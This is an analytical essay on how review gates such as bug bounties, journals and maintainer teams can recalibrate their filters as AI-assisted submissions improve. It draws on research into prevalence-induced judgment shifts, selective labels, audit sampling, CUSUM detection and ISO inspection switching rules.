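In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) gave people no feedback. In one experiment, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, blue dots became rare after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

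In another of their experiments, which resembles a review gate much more closely, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for research on people. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, they were rejecting ambiguous proposals that they would have approved at the start, such as giving people a plant that supposedly cures itching but really causes it.

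This appears to contradict the luggage experiments, where rare targets made people less willing to report one. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed that feedback explains much of the difference. They had 51 people judge coloured dots with and without feedback, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. With feedback, people became stricter about what counted as blue, and without it they became looser. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) barely changed in either case. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms.

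These results suggest an untested prediction about AI submissions. As real slop becomes rare, reviewers may apply the word to ever milder faults, such as a long-winded description, an unnecessary code comment or a phrase that sounds like a chatbot. Reviewers who close a submission as slop seldom learn whether they were right, so the experiments without feedback are the better guide to their behavior. The rejection rate could then stay high after submissions improved, and reviewers would believe that little had changed.

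The effect may be weaker in practice. Caruso and colleagues note that in several realistic search tasks, people without feedback stopped being too strict about rare targets but did not become reliably too loose. The students' proposals averaged 25 words, and real reviewers have much more information. Curl's team did not apply the label more broadly as slop became rare. The team examines every report closely enough to find out whether the flaw exists, which gives it the feedback that a quick filter lacks.

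Feedback also affects how long a habit lasts. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed decisions by several hundred people, from novices to doctors, who used an app to judge whether photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. People who had just judged 80 images with feedback, few of them cancer, were less willing to call anything cancer in the next set, while those who had seen many cancers with feedback were more willing. Sets without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one. The carry-over was small to moderate, but it was as strong in the second half of the next set as in the first, and it did not vary significantly with the delay between sets, which could be overnight.

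A maintainer who spent 2025 confirming that report after report was worthless had the kind of experience that makes people strict. If the same effect applies, the maintainer would stay strict into 2026 and get no feedback on the good reports they rejected as a result.

### Rules, calendars and bans

An individual reviewer adjusts a little with every case, but a written rule stays the same until someone proposes a change and persuades colleagues to accept it. The submitters whose good work the rule keeps out usually have the most to gain from a change, but they have no vote.

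A team may also credit its rule with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Slop all but disappeared at curl after the bounty ended, but the Linux kernel's security list, which had no bounty to end, improved at about the same time. Better tools probably explain a good part of both recoveries, and curl's experience alone can't show how much the money mattered. A team that credited the whole improvement to ending the bounty might conclude that bringing it back would be reckless.

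Conferences and many grant programmes run once a year, which adds a further delay. Their organisers base each round's rules on what they saw in the last one, and usually can't change them until the next. The kernel's list went from mostly slop to mostly correct reports in less than a year, so a yearly programme facing a similar change could spend a whole round enforcing rules written for submissions it no longer receives.

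Published research lags too. In spring 2026, an editor who consulted Kusumegi and colleagues' 2025 study of AI-assisted writing would have relied on manuscripts nearly two years old, written with models that most authors had since replaced.

A ban is harder to correct than a strict filter, because some submissions still pass the filter and their quality gives reviewers a hint that something has changed. Suppose the good share of submissions rises from 5% to 60% and the filter in the earlier example stays the same. The number that pass rises from 7 in every 100 to 29, and the good share of those rises from about a third to 93%. Reviewers may misread this improvement as proof that the filter works, but they can at least see it. An institution that bans AI submissions gets no such evidence, so the reason for the ban can disappear without anyone there noticing.

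During Google's pause, for instance, the company can learn about the quality of outside reports only from its other programmes and from other organisations. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, which at least sets a date for reconsidering, unlike an open-ended ban. But better submissions don't make every ban obsolete. The kernel bars AI patches from its staging area to keep easy work for newcomers, and that rule would make sense even if every patch were perfect.

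### The cost of an outdated cutoff

The cutoff formula can be used to calculate the harm from a lag. Suppose again that the filter's d′ is 1.5 and that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, so a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 5. The cutoff was set when 5% of submissions were good and has not changed since. The table shows the results for 100 submissions as the share of good ones rises.

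| Good share of submissions | Good ones lost, old cutoff | Good ones lost, best cutoff | Cost, old cutoff | Cost, best cutoff | Cost with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 3 | 19 | 19 | 95 |
| 15% | 8 | 4 | 46 | 36 | 85 |
| 30% | 17 | 3 | 87 | 44 | 70 |
| 60% | 33 | 1 | 169 | 34 | 40 |
| 80% | 44 | under 1 | 223 | 19 | 20 |

When 60% of submissions are good, the old cutoff misses 33 good submissions in every 100 instead of 1, and the total loss is 169 units instead of 34. Almost all of that loss comes from the missed submissions, since the filter still lets through only two bad ones.

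Removing the filter would lose 40 units, less than a quarter of the loss from keeping the old one. The old filter becomes worse than no filter once about a quarter of submissions are good, so a team that waits for a majority of good submissions before reconsidering it will have been losing more than it saves for some time. Early in the change, when 15% of submissions are good, the outdated cutoff loses only 10 units more than the best one, so a project in curl's position loses little by adapting slowly if it wants only vulnerability reports.

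The loss from the lag also depends on the value of what the filter rejects. If the new good submissions are mostly minor bugs or duplicates, a miss may be no worse than a false alarm. At a 60% share, the loss is then 35 units with the old cutoff and 22 with the best one, a difference of 13 units instead of 134. The lag does the most harm where AI has improved the substance of submissions and each one is hard to replace, and little where someone else will soon submit the same finding.

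### A macOS flaw and Apple's limit on reports

In 2026 Apple began to limit how many reports each security researcher could have open at once, and imposed temporary waiting periods, because AI-written reports of invented or purely theoretical flaws were overwhelming its engineers. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report on the policy. Bynario, a small security firm in Milan, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks. One was in Screen Sharing, which lets people control a Mac remotely. Bynario estimated that this flaw would sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. When the firm tried to report it, Apple's system refused the report because the firm had reached its limit.

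An attacker could use the macOS flaw to read protected data or create files with full administrative rights, but only if the Mac's owner had enabled an old type of password login, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* gives the flaw's severity as 8.6 out of 10.

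The delay was less serious than some of the coverage suggests. Apple itself contacted Bynario, investigated the flaw and released a fix on July 27. Two days later, Bynario's researcher Alfredo Pesoli published an account describing the flaw as a way to run commands remotely with full rights. The public story began with that account, according to Fitzl's *Inside the screensharingd Bugs*, so users had a fix before most people knew there was a problem. *No Country for Old Passwords*, a reconstruction of events by the security firm Calif, lists "others" besides Pesoli who reported the flaw before the fix. The limit therefore delayed one report of a serious flaw by an unknown number of days, and Apple staff had to make up for it by hand.

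The case still shows how a filter built for slop can fail. The limit counts open reports regardless of quality, so it restricts a team with 50 plausible findings more than it restricts 50 people with one invented flaw each. Apple does accept AI-assisted findings that researchers have tested, and recent security notices credit work done with Claude and Codex, but the limit applied before anyone could look at the report.

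Screen Sharing was also a component where delay was dangerous. Several researchers found different flaws there at around the same time. According to Calif, one of them never reported his flaw to Apple, and the July update fixed it without mentioning it. SecurityWeek describes that flaw as the most severe of the group because it let an attacker take over a Mac remotely without logging in. On August 6, Apple fixed another flaw, which let attackers in without a valid password. Tanium's *Critical macOS Screen Sharing Authentication Bypass* reports that by August 18 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Nothing suggests that Apple's limit delayed a report of that flaw, but its use shows that attackers were interested in the same code in the same weeks.

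### Attackers and lost submitters

When many people can find a flaw with ordinary tools, leaving a report unread becomes more dangerous over time. Suppose four people a month find a particular flaw and one finder in forty keeps it for an attack. The chance that an attacker has it is about 10% after one month and about 45% after six. These numbers are illustrative, but the risk grows with time at other rates too. If a project took half a year to notice that the reports it was filtering out had improved, the flaws in them would stay open for about as long, unless someone reached the project another way.

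Good submitters who leave are harder to count, because people who stop submitting rarely announce it. Suppose that three in ten good submitters give up after a rejection, roughly the share who felt discouraged in the survey of failed pull requests. Suppose also that nobody replaces them and that bad submissions keep coming because they take almost no effort to make. With the outdated cutoff in the table, the share of good submissions would fall from 60% to about 38% after five rounds.

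By then, the filter would have helped create the poor mix of submissions that seems to justify it. It would still be much too strict, since the best cutoff at a share of 38% is close to 0 and the old one is 1.64. But someone who checked only at that point would find less wrong than someone who had checked at the start, and would not see the contributors who had left.

### The review death spiral

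People with weak papers also respond to how well a filter works, and a model of journals by biologist Carl Bergstrom and statistician Kevin Gross describes how their response can reinforce itself. When reviewers have too much to read, their judgements become less accurate. Acceptance then depends more on luck, which gives weak papers a better chance, so more people submit them and reviewers have still more to read. *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) calls this the review death spiral and adds AI tools to the model.

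In their version, each potential author has a paper of a certain quality, and a reviewer's score is that quality plus a random error. The variance of the error is

$$\sigma^2(S)=\sigma_0^2\left(1+\alpha\,\max\left(0,\frac{S}{K}-1\right)\right)$$

Here *S* is the share of potential authors who submit, *K* is the share that reviewers can handle comfortably, σ₀² is the error variance of reviewers who aren't overloaded, and α sets how quickly overload makes them worse. If α is 1, for example, receiving twice as many papers as they can handle comfortably doubles the error variance.

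An author submits if the chance of acceptance times the reward *v* is at least the cost of submitting, *c*. That chance depends on how many others submit, because the number of submissions determines how noisy the reviews are. Liu and Tan look for an equilibrium, where the number of people who choose to submit, *S*, matches the number everyone expected.

AI writing tools lower *c*. At first this raises submissions gradually, but below a certain cost the moderate equilibrium disappears and almost everyone submits. In one run this happens when about 70% of authors have adopted the tools, although the point depends on the assumed values. Liu and Tan compare four scenarios.

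| Scenario | Cost of submitting | Reviewer capacity | Basic review error | Share who submit | Average quality of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 53% | 0.447 |
| Writing gets cheaper, reviewing does not improve | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 0.346 |
| Reviewing improves, writing costs barely change | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 46% | 0.481 |
| Both improve | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.422 |

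The quality figures in the last column can be compared with the average for all potential papers, about 0.286. Accepted papers are 0.16 above that average before AI, but only 0.06 above it in the second scenario. The journal still picks better papers than a lottery would, but it has lost more than half of its advantage. Some of that advantage came from authors rather than reviewers, since nearly half of authors used to judge their own papers too weak to send.

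In the model, once nearly everyone submits, doubling the reviewers' capacity doesn't return the journal to its moderate state, but cutting their basic error by about half can. Under some conditions, a journal can settle in either the moderate state or the crowded one. The damage can therefore persist after its cause is gone, and a measure strong enough to prevent a collapse may be too weak to reverse it.

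Liu and Tan conclude that AI-assisted reviewing is necessary, because too few human reviewers are available to improve accuracy enough. They compare equal changes of 0.15 in submission cost, capacity and review error, and find that the harm from a lower submission cost is nearly twice the benefit from more accurate reviewing. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the three quantities have different units and the review error, which started at 0.06, can't fall by 0.15.

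A more important limitation is that each author's paper has a fixed quality in the model, so AI makes submitting easier but never improves the work. In 2026, however, curl and the kernel received more reports, and a larger share of them were correct. The model leaves out the main change in cases like these, where AI improves the work itself. It fits review gates better where AI mostly adds polish, which is closer to the evidence on manuscripts.

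The model assumes that review gets less accurate with each additional paper, which is also uncertain. NeurIPS committees were about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014, despite the growth in submissions. Conferences can recruit more reviewers as they grow. Volunteer projects are more vulnerable to rising volume, since a team of seven maintainers can't easily grow to thirty-five.

### Relaxing too early

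A gate can also loosen its filter after a few good months and then find that the change did not last. Volunteers in the ellipse experiment similarly kept moving their cutoffs while the true share was constant, because they gave so much weight to the last few cases. With the weights Norton and colleagues fitted, the running average of a steady 20% share would typically stray by about 12 percentage points. The pull towards even odds may be a sensible defence against these swings, though it makes people slow to accept that a share is extreme.

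An estimate of submission quality based on a longer period is steadier but slower to reflect a real change. A maintainer who averages over the last two years will overlook a change that happened last spring, while one who judges by last week will change the rules every month in response to random variation.

When a project receives few reports, their quality can often seem to improve by chance. Suppose a project receives 30 reports a month and 5% of them are good throughout the year. It typically gets one or two good reports a month, but in any given month there is a 6% chance of four or more, which would put the share of good reports at 13% or higher. The chance of at least one such month in a year is slightly better than even. Chance alone can't plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 60%, however. With a change that large, the greater danger is that it is real but temporary, or that submitters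 will behave differently once the gate is relaxed. For instance, restoring a cash reward could bring back the people who sent slop to collect it.

Under the table's assumptions, a gate that uses the best cutoff for a 60% share of good submissions when the share is really 5% loses 69 units per 100 submissions instead of 19, an extra 50. Keeping the 5% cutoff when the share is really 60% adds a loss of 134. If those were the only two possible shares and the only two cutoffs available, the gate should relax once there is at least a 27% chance that the improvement is real. If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, that threshold rises to about 37%. In both cases, waiting until the improvement is fairly certain means relaxing too late.

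That calculation treats every wasted reading as equally harmful, which fits a company with paid staff better than a group of volunteers. Under the relaxed cutoff, 74 of every 100 submissions would go to full review instead of 7, and 69 of the 74 would be bad. At an hour and a half of expert time per report, the lowest of Stenberg's 2025 figures, reading the bad ones would take more than 100 hours instead of about 7. A team whose members have three hours a week to spare can't keep that up for long, and if they quit, tightening the filter again won't bring them back. A small volunteer project therefore has good reason to ask for more evidence of an improvement than Apple or Google would need.

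## Measuring quality and adjusting the filter

To relax or tighten its filter at the right time, a review institution has to know what share of its current submissions are good. Its records of submissions and decisions can't reliably show this, because they show true quality only for submissions that somebody read properly, and the filter determined which ones were read.

### Why a gate's own records mislead

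Medical researchers have the same difficulty, which they call *verification bias*, when they evaluate a quick test. Patients who test positive usually go on to a definitive test, such as a biopsy, but most who test negative do not. If researchers count only the people who had both tests, they leave out most of the cases the quick test missed, so it seems better at finding disease than it is. They also leave out most of the healthy people it correctly cleared, so it seems worse at clearing them than it is.

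The outdated filter in the previous section, which a team set when 5% of submissions were good and kept until 60% were, shows how large the distortion can be. Of every 100 submissions, it passes 27 good ones and 2 bad ones, and rejects 33 good ones and 38 bad ones. Suppose the team reads everything that passes and one in ten of the rejected submissions. Among the submissions the team has read, the filter passed 89% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones. Among all submissions, it passed 44% and 5%. A team that trusted its records would think the filter was too lenient and make it stricter, although the filter is already far too strict.

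Machine learning researchers call the same problem *selective labels*. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of bail, where researchers studying risk predictions can see whether a defendant was arrested again only if a judge released them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases in hiring, lending, financial auditing and content moderation. A project that trains an AI filter on its own past decisions would also have this problem, because the filter would learn nothing about good submissions of a kind the maintainers always closed.

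Statisticians often repair a skewed sample by giving extra weight to cases that resemble the missing ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain that this often fails for selective labels, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. If reviewers never read a certain kind of submission, they have no similar cases to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest filling in the missing labels with the experts' own decisions where experts consistently agree. That is risky after a sudden change in the quality of submissions, because reviewers may all agree on a judgement that was right a year earlier but no longer is.

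A random audit avoids the problem by giving every submission some chance of a full review. This is the *overlap* condition in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). The paper also covers decision-makers who rely on information that nobody recorded, where the data can only narrow the answer to a range without an audit. If the team in the example had picked its one in ten at random, it could have counted each of those submissions ten times to estimate the true figures.

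### What happened to rejected manuscripts

Journals can sometimes find their mistaken rejections without an audit, because rejected papers often appear elsewhere. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals accepted 62. Other journals eventually published 757 of the 946 rejected papers, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). Papers that reviewers liked better generally received more citations later, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, and editors rejected 12 of those without outside review.

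The journals accepted so few papers that picking 62 of the 819 eventually published papers at random would miss all 14 exceptional papers about a third of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the journals were worse than chance at recognising exceptional work, though it gives no sign that they were better.

Other journals seem to have made fewer mistakes. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) surveyed researchers with papers in 146 ecology journals about where they had previously submitted those manuscripts, and received 10,580 usable replies. Only 3.8% of rejected manuscripts later earned more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers rejected by a simulation journal averaged 13.7 citations when other journals published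 them, compared with 34.4 for its own articles.

Citations are a poor substitute for a second review, however. Paine and Fox point out that readers tend to cite prominent journals more, so a rejected paper can lose citations because of where it ended up. Reviewers' comments may also have improved the paper before it appeared. Their survey could not include manuscripts that were never published, and authors seem to have under-reported their rejections. At the five journals with official figures, the rejection rates authors reported were 58 to 71% of the true rates.

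The two sets of findings are consistent if outstanding papers are a small share of a very large number of rejected papers. The 14 top papers were only 1.5% of those the medical journals rejected. An editor who reread a random handful of rejected manuscripts would probably have found none of the 14.

This kind of follow-up is also slow. The medical papers had about ten years to collect citations, and in the ecology survey, manuscripts rejected at least once took an average of 478 days to be published. Vulnerability programmes can find their mistakes sooner by comparing each newly confirmed flaw with the reports they have already closed. This takes almost no effort, but it reveals a wrongly closed report only if somebody reports the flaw again.

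### Auditing the rejected pile

Institutions should audit the filter by mixing a random sample of rejected submissions into the ordinary queue, because a reviewer who knows that the filter rejected a submission may look for reasons to agree.

If none of *n* audited submissions is good, the true share of good submissions is probably below 3/*n*, a limit known as the *rule of three*. For 60 audited submissions, the limit is 5%. If the true share were 5%, the chance of finding 60 bad ones in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and a higher share would make that result even less likely.

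A team needs far fewer checks to notice that a filter is badly outdated. The table shows how often an audit of ten rejected submissions would give a warning if the team kept the cutoff it chose for a 5% share.

| Good share of all submissions | Good share of rejected ones | Chance that at least one of ten is good | Chance that at least two of ten are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 26% | 3% |
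| 15% | 9% | 63% | 24% |
| 30% | 20% | 89% | 63% |
| 60% | 47% | over 99% | 98% |

Finding one good submission in a sample of ten means little, since that happens a quarter of the time when the filter is working as intended. Finding two is a strong sign that the filter is not working as intended.

The share of good submissions among the rejected ones also shows when the filter does more harm than good. If more than one in six rejected submissions are good, the team would do better to read everything. One in six is the break-even chance worked out earlier, which assumes a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm.

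To estimate the share of all submissions that are good, the team combines its audit of rejected submissions with its reviews of those that passed. In the 60% case, the filter passes 29% of submissions, of which 93% are good, and rejects 71%, of which 47% are good. The overall share is 0.29 × 0.93 + 0.71 × 0.47, or about 60%.

### Estimating quality from the pass rate

If a team knows how accurate its filter is, it can estimate the share of good submissions from the pass rate alone. The pass rate is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*, where *H* and *F* are the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Solving for *p* gives

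$$p=\frac{\text{pass rate}-F}{H-F}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical surveys, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI systems that grade other AI systems. Suppose a filter passes 25% of submissions and correctly classifies 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Then *p* is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 19%. The filter passes more submissions than there are good ones because most submissions are bad, so it wrongly passes more bad ones than it wrongly rejects good ones.

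Correcting for a classifier's errors sometimes barely changes the result. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security weaknesses in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a check on 200 skills, it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and cleared 94.2% of the safe ones, so the corrected share of vulnerable skills is 26.5%. The two shares are close because the missed skills and false alarms almost cancelled out, though errors weren't rare.

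The estimate becomes unreliable when the filter can barely distinguish good submissions from bad ones, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). A chance error of 5 percentage points in the pass rate moves the estimate by about 6 points when *H* − *F* is 0.8, and by 25 points when it is 0.2.

If a gate accepts almost no AI-assisted work, its low acceptance rate can't show whether the work is bad. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a similar problem in an AI judge that noticed only about a fifth of the faults in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. When such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate of faulty cases could be anywhere from 29 to 56%, and when it flags none, the true rate could be anything.

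A more serious problem for review gates is that the filter's error rates can change. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen formula on 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, after measuring its AI classifier's accuracy on 164 pairs. The calculation assumes that the classifier was equally accurate on all the pairs, but this may not be true at a review gate. Suppose 19% of submissions stay good, but AI polish raises the share of bad submissions that pass from 10% to 20%. The pass rate then rises from 25% to 33%, and a team using the old error rates would calculate that 29% of submissions are good. It might relax its filter even though only the writing of bad submissions had improved.

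Automated classifiers need a further adjustment. Many of them give each submission a probability of being good, which depends on how common good submissions were in the training data. If only the mix has changed, and good and bad submissions each look the same as before, statisticians call the change *label shift* and correct for it by rescaling the odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{p_{\text{new}}/(1-p_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{old}}/(1-p_{\text{old}})}$$

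If a classifier was trained when 5% of submissions were good and 60% are good now, the odds it assigns need to be multiplied by 28.5. A report it scores at 10%, or odds of one to nine, really has about a 76% chance of being good. A team that reads anything with more than a one in six chance would have discarded this report based on the uncorrected score. The team can estimate the new share of good submissions from the classifier's pass rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which is the two-category version of label-shift correction. With more categories, such as vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and inventions, the team solves one such equation for each.

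Good submissions in 2026 probably don't look like good submissions from 2019, though, so label shift alone is unlikely to describe what happened at curl or the kernel. A safer estimate starts from recent audits and uses the filter only to refine them. One such method, PPI++, takes the good share in a random sample of all submissions and adds

$$\lambda\times(\text{pass rate for all submissions}-\text{pass rate for the sample})$$

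where λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as steady as possible. If 50% of 40 audited submissions were good, and the filter passed 45% of those 40 but 40% of everything that month, the sample was probably a little better than average. With λ at 0.6, the estimate falls to 47%. If the filter has become useless, λ should be close to zero and the estimate relies on the audit.

An AI reviewer could do the audits too, but its mistakes matter most when good submissions are very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 is a true case, an AI labeller that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others produces about as many false cases as real ones.

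### How quickly an estimate catches up

A simple way to keep the estimate current is a running average that gives each newly checked submission a weight of 5%. If the old share was 5% and the true share jumps to 60%, the average after *n* checks will typically be

$$60\%-55\%\times0.95^{n}$$

The average reaches 50% after about 33 checks, which takes about four months at two checks a week or five weeks at seven. The checks have to be a random sample of all submissions, or the average will reflect only what the filter let through.

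The team can act sooner, because the average passes 25%, the level at which the old filter becomes worse than no filter, after about nine checks. A weight of 20% would bring the average to 50% after eight checks, but the average would also vary more by chance. When the true share is a steady 5%, the average typically strays from it by 3.5 percentage points with the smaller weight and by 7 with the larger.

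Change-point tests check only whether the share of good submissions has changed. The best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum). To detect a rise from 5% to 60%, a team could start at zero, add 3 points for each good submission it checks, subtract 1 for each bad one without going below zero, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 6. The points come from the likelihood ratios. A good submission is 12 times as likely after the change as before, and a bad one is about 0.42 times as likely.

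If the share stays at 5%, this test gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks, or once in three and a half years at two checks a week. The alarm comes after about four checks on average if the share jumps to 60%, and after about 12 if it rises only to 30%. To watch for a fall from 60% back to 5%, the team can run the same test in reverse, adding 1 for each bad submission and subtracting 3 for each good one. That version detects the fall after about seven checks and gives a false alarm about once in 380.

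CUSUM is quick partly because it doesn't estimate the new share. An alarm means the share has probably risen, but it doesn't show whether the share is now 30% or 60%, and those call for different cutoffs. CUSUM and the running average work well together, with an alarm prompting a larger audit and the average following the new level.

### Switching rules in factory inspection

Factories have had written rules for changing the strictness of inspection since the Second World War, when the US military wanted to avoid testing every munition. The international version is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition appeared in January 2026. An inspector takes a random sample from each lot, or batch of goods, and accepts the lot if the sample contains few enough faulty items. The buyer and supplier first agree on an acceptance quality limit, which the standard defines as the "worst tolerable" level of quality.

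Inspection starts at a normal level. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when it changes:

| Current level | What happens | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive lots pass | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 lots fail | Inspection stops |
| Normal | Switching score reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 lot fails | Normal |

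The *switching score* measures a run of good results. According to *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, an online textbook chapter, a lot that passes under a plan allowing no more than one faulty item adds 2 points, and any failure resets the score to zero. A supplier needs 15 passes in a row, which add up to 30 points. Under plans that allow more faulty items, a lot adds 3 points only if it would also have passed at the next stricter quality limit.

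Changing levels works better than keeping either one. The textbook describes a simpler scheme by Romboski, in which inspectors always test 20 items. The normal plan allows one faulty item and the tightened plan allows none. Inspectors switch to the tightened plan after any batch fails and back after any batch passes. The textbook's formula gives these results for suppliers with 2% and 8% faulty goods.

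| Plan | Lots accepted at 2% faulty | Lots accepted at 8% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always normal | 94% | 52% |
| Always tightened | 67% | 19% |
| Switching | 92% | 28% |

The good supplier does almost as well as under the normal plan, and the buyer gets most of the protection of the tightened plan, with no extra testing.

The new edition adds *skip-lot* inspection for suppliers with a very good record. After ten lots meet the criteria, the inspector checks a random two lots in five and accepts the others unseen, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO 2859-1*, which reproduces part of the final draft. The draft also applies to records and administrative procedures, so the idea of using such rules outside a factory isn't new.

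### Switching rules for a review gate

A review gate can't copy these numbers. An ISO inspector tests a random sample at every level, so the results describe the whole lot. A quick filter doesn't choose at random, so the gate has to add its own random audit. It also shouldn't reject a whole batch because some of it is bad, since the good submissions come from different people than the bad ones.

The factory rules also suit a different balance of harms. ISO inspectors tighten after two failures and relax only after a long run of successes, which makes sense if a faulty shipment is worse than an unnecessary test. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) describes tightening as automatic but leaves reduced inspection to the discretion of whoever is in charge. Where rejecting a good submission does more harm than passing a bad one, that arrangement would prolong the filter's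 lag, because strict rules would take effect at once and relaxation would wait for someone to propose it.

A version for a gate with a d′ of 1.5, where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, could work like this:

1. The team writes down three cutoffs in advance: strict (1.64), middle (0.24) and light (−0.59). These suit good shares of 5%, 30% and 60%.
2. At fixed intervals, it audits ten randomly chosen rejected submissions.
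3. If at least two of the ten are good, it moves one level looser. Under the strict cutoff, this happens after 3% of audits when 5% of submissions are good, and after 98% when 60% are.
4. If no more than two of the last 20 submissions that passed were good, it moves one level stricter. Reviewers read these anyway, so the check costs nothing. Under the light cutoff, a block of 20 triggers the move about 85% of the time when only 5% of submissions are good, and practically never when 60% are.
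5. If reviewers can't keep up even at the strict level, the gate closes until a stated date. During the closure it still reads a small random sample of what people try to send.

The last rule differs most from factory practice. When inspection stops under ISO 2859-1, the supplier has to improve its process before inspection resumes. A review gate has no single supplier to do that, so it needs a date and a sample of submissions to find out whether they have improved. Google's pause has something close to a date, but nothing in its announcement suggests a sample.

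Moving one level at a time limits the damage from a false alarm. It also slows large changes, since a gate at the strict level needs at least two audits to reach the light one. A team that finds five good submissions in ten has enough evidence to skip the middle level.

### Cervical screening after HPV vaccination

Public health programmes have to make similar adjustments when a disease becomes rarer. England began vaccinating girls against HPV in 2008, and according to Gavi's *HPV vaccine means young women are no longer dying from cervical cancer*, no woman aged 20 to 24 in England died of cervical cancer between 2020 and 2024. As a disease becomes rarer, each round of screening finds fewer cases and a larger share of positive results are false alarms, so a programme should eventually screen less. Similarly, a review gate has less reason to filter as bad submissions become rarer.

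Health authorities have reacted cautiously and at different speeds. In 2020 the American Cancer Society raised its recommended starting age for screening from 21 to 25, partly because vaccinated women were reaching that age. Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *A rising share of women have had no cervical cancer screening* that the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, still recommends a test every three years from age 21. Levin-Scherz thinks vaccination could one day make the cancer so rare that screening is no longer worth doing.

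England's new five-year screening interval for women who test negative for HPV follows a different principle. It depends on each woman's own test result, whether or not she has been vaccinated, rather than on the average risk in her age group.

Averages can be dangerous because they can hide the people most at risk, such as American women who have had neither cervical screening nor vaccination. *Never-Screened Cervical Cancer Rates Climb Among US Women* (Grossi, 2026) reports that the share of women aged 21 to 29 who had never been screened rose from 12.5% in 2005 to 31.9% in 2023. Vaccination in the same age group rose from 5.7% in 2008 to 54% in 2019. But nearly 8 million women in the group are unvaccinated, and almost a third of them have never been screened either.

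A gate that relaxes because its average submission has improved can make the same mistake. If emailed reports are mostly good and reports through a bounty platform are mostly bad, a single cutoff will be too strict for email and too lenient for the platform. ISO 2859-1 avoids this by applying its rules separately to each producer and production process. A gate could likewise keep a separate quality estimate for each route or type of submission that receives enough reports to measure.

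Health services know years in advance when a vaccinated group will reach screening age, so they can plan changes to screening. Maintainers can't tell when the next AI model will improve submissions, and may not know which model a submitter used. Even though Ireland's health service can plan ahead and aims to eliminate cervical cancer as a public health problem by 2040, HSE's *Two years on* describes how it is still expanding access to screening while it gathers evidence on the vaccine's effect. Maintainers can do the equivalent by continuing to audit after they relax a review gate.

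### Audit costs, small gates and strategic submitters

Audits take time from the people who have the least to spare. At the earlier low estimate of an hour and a half each, ten audits take 15 hours. Sixty take 90 hours, which a small volunteer team would struggle to find.

Finding good submissions offsets some or all of the effort of auditing. In the units used earlier, reading a bad submission loses 1 and rescuing a good one gains 5. When the strict filter is right for the current mix, ten audits have a net loss of about 8 units. When the filter is outdated and 47% of rejected submissions are good, ten audits have a net gain of about 18, before counting the benefit of correcting the filter.

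These figures give a rough guide to how often a gate should audit. Suppose the good share jumps from 5% to 60% about once every two years, and the outdated filter then loses 135 more units per 100 submissions than the best one. At seven submissions a week, the total loss is lowest with an audit of ten rejected submissions about every three months. At two a week, it is lowest with the same audit about every six months. Gates should audit less often if a miss matters less or quality changes less abruptly.

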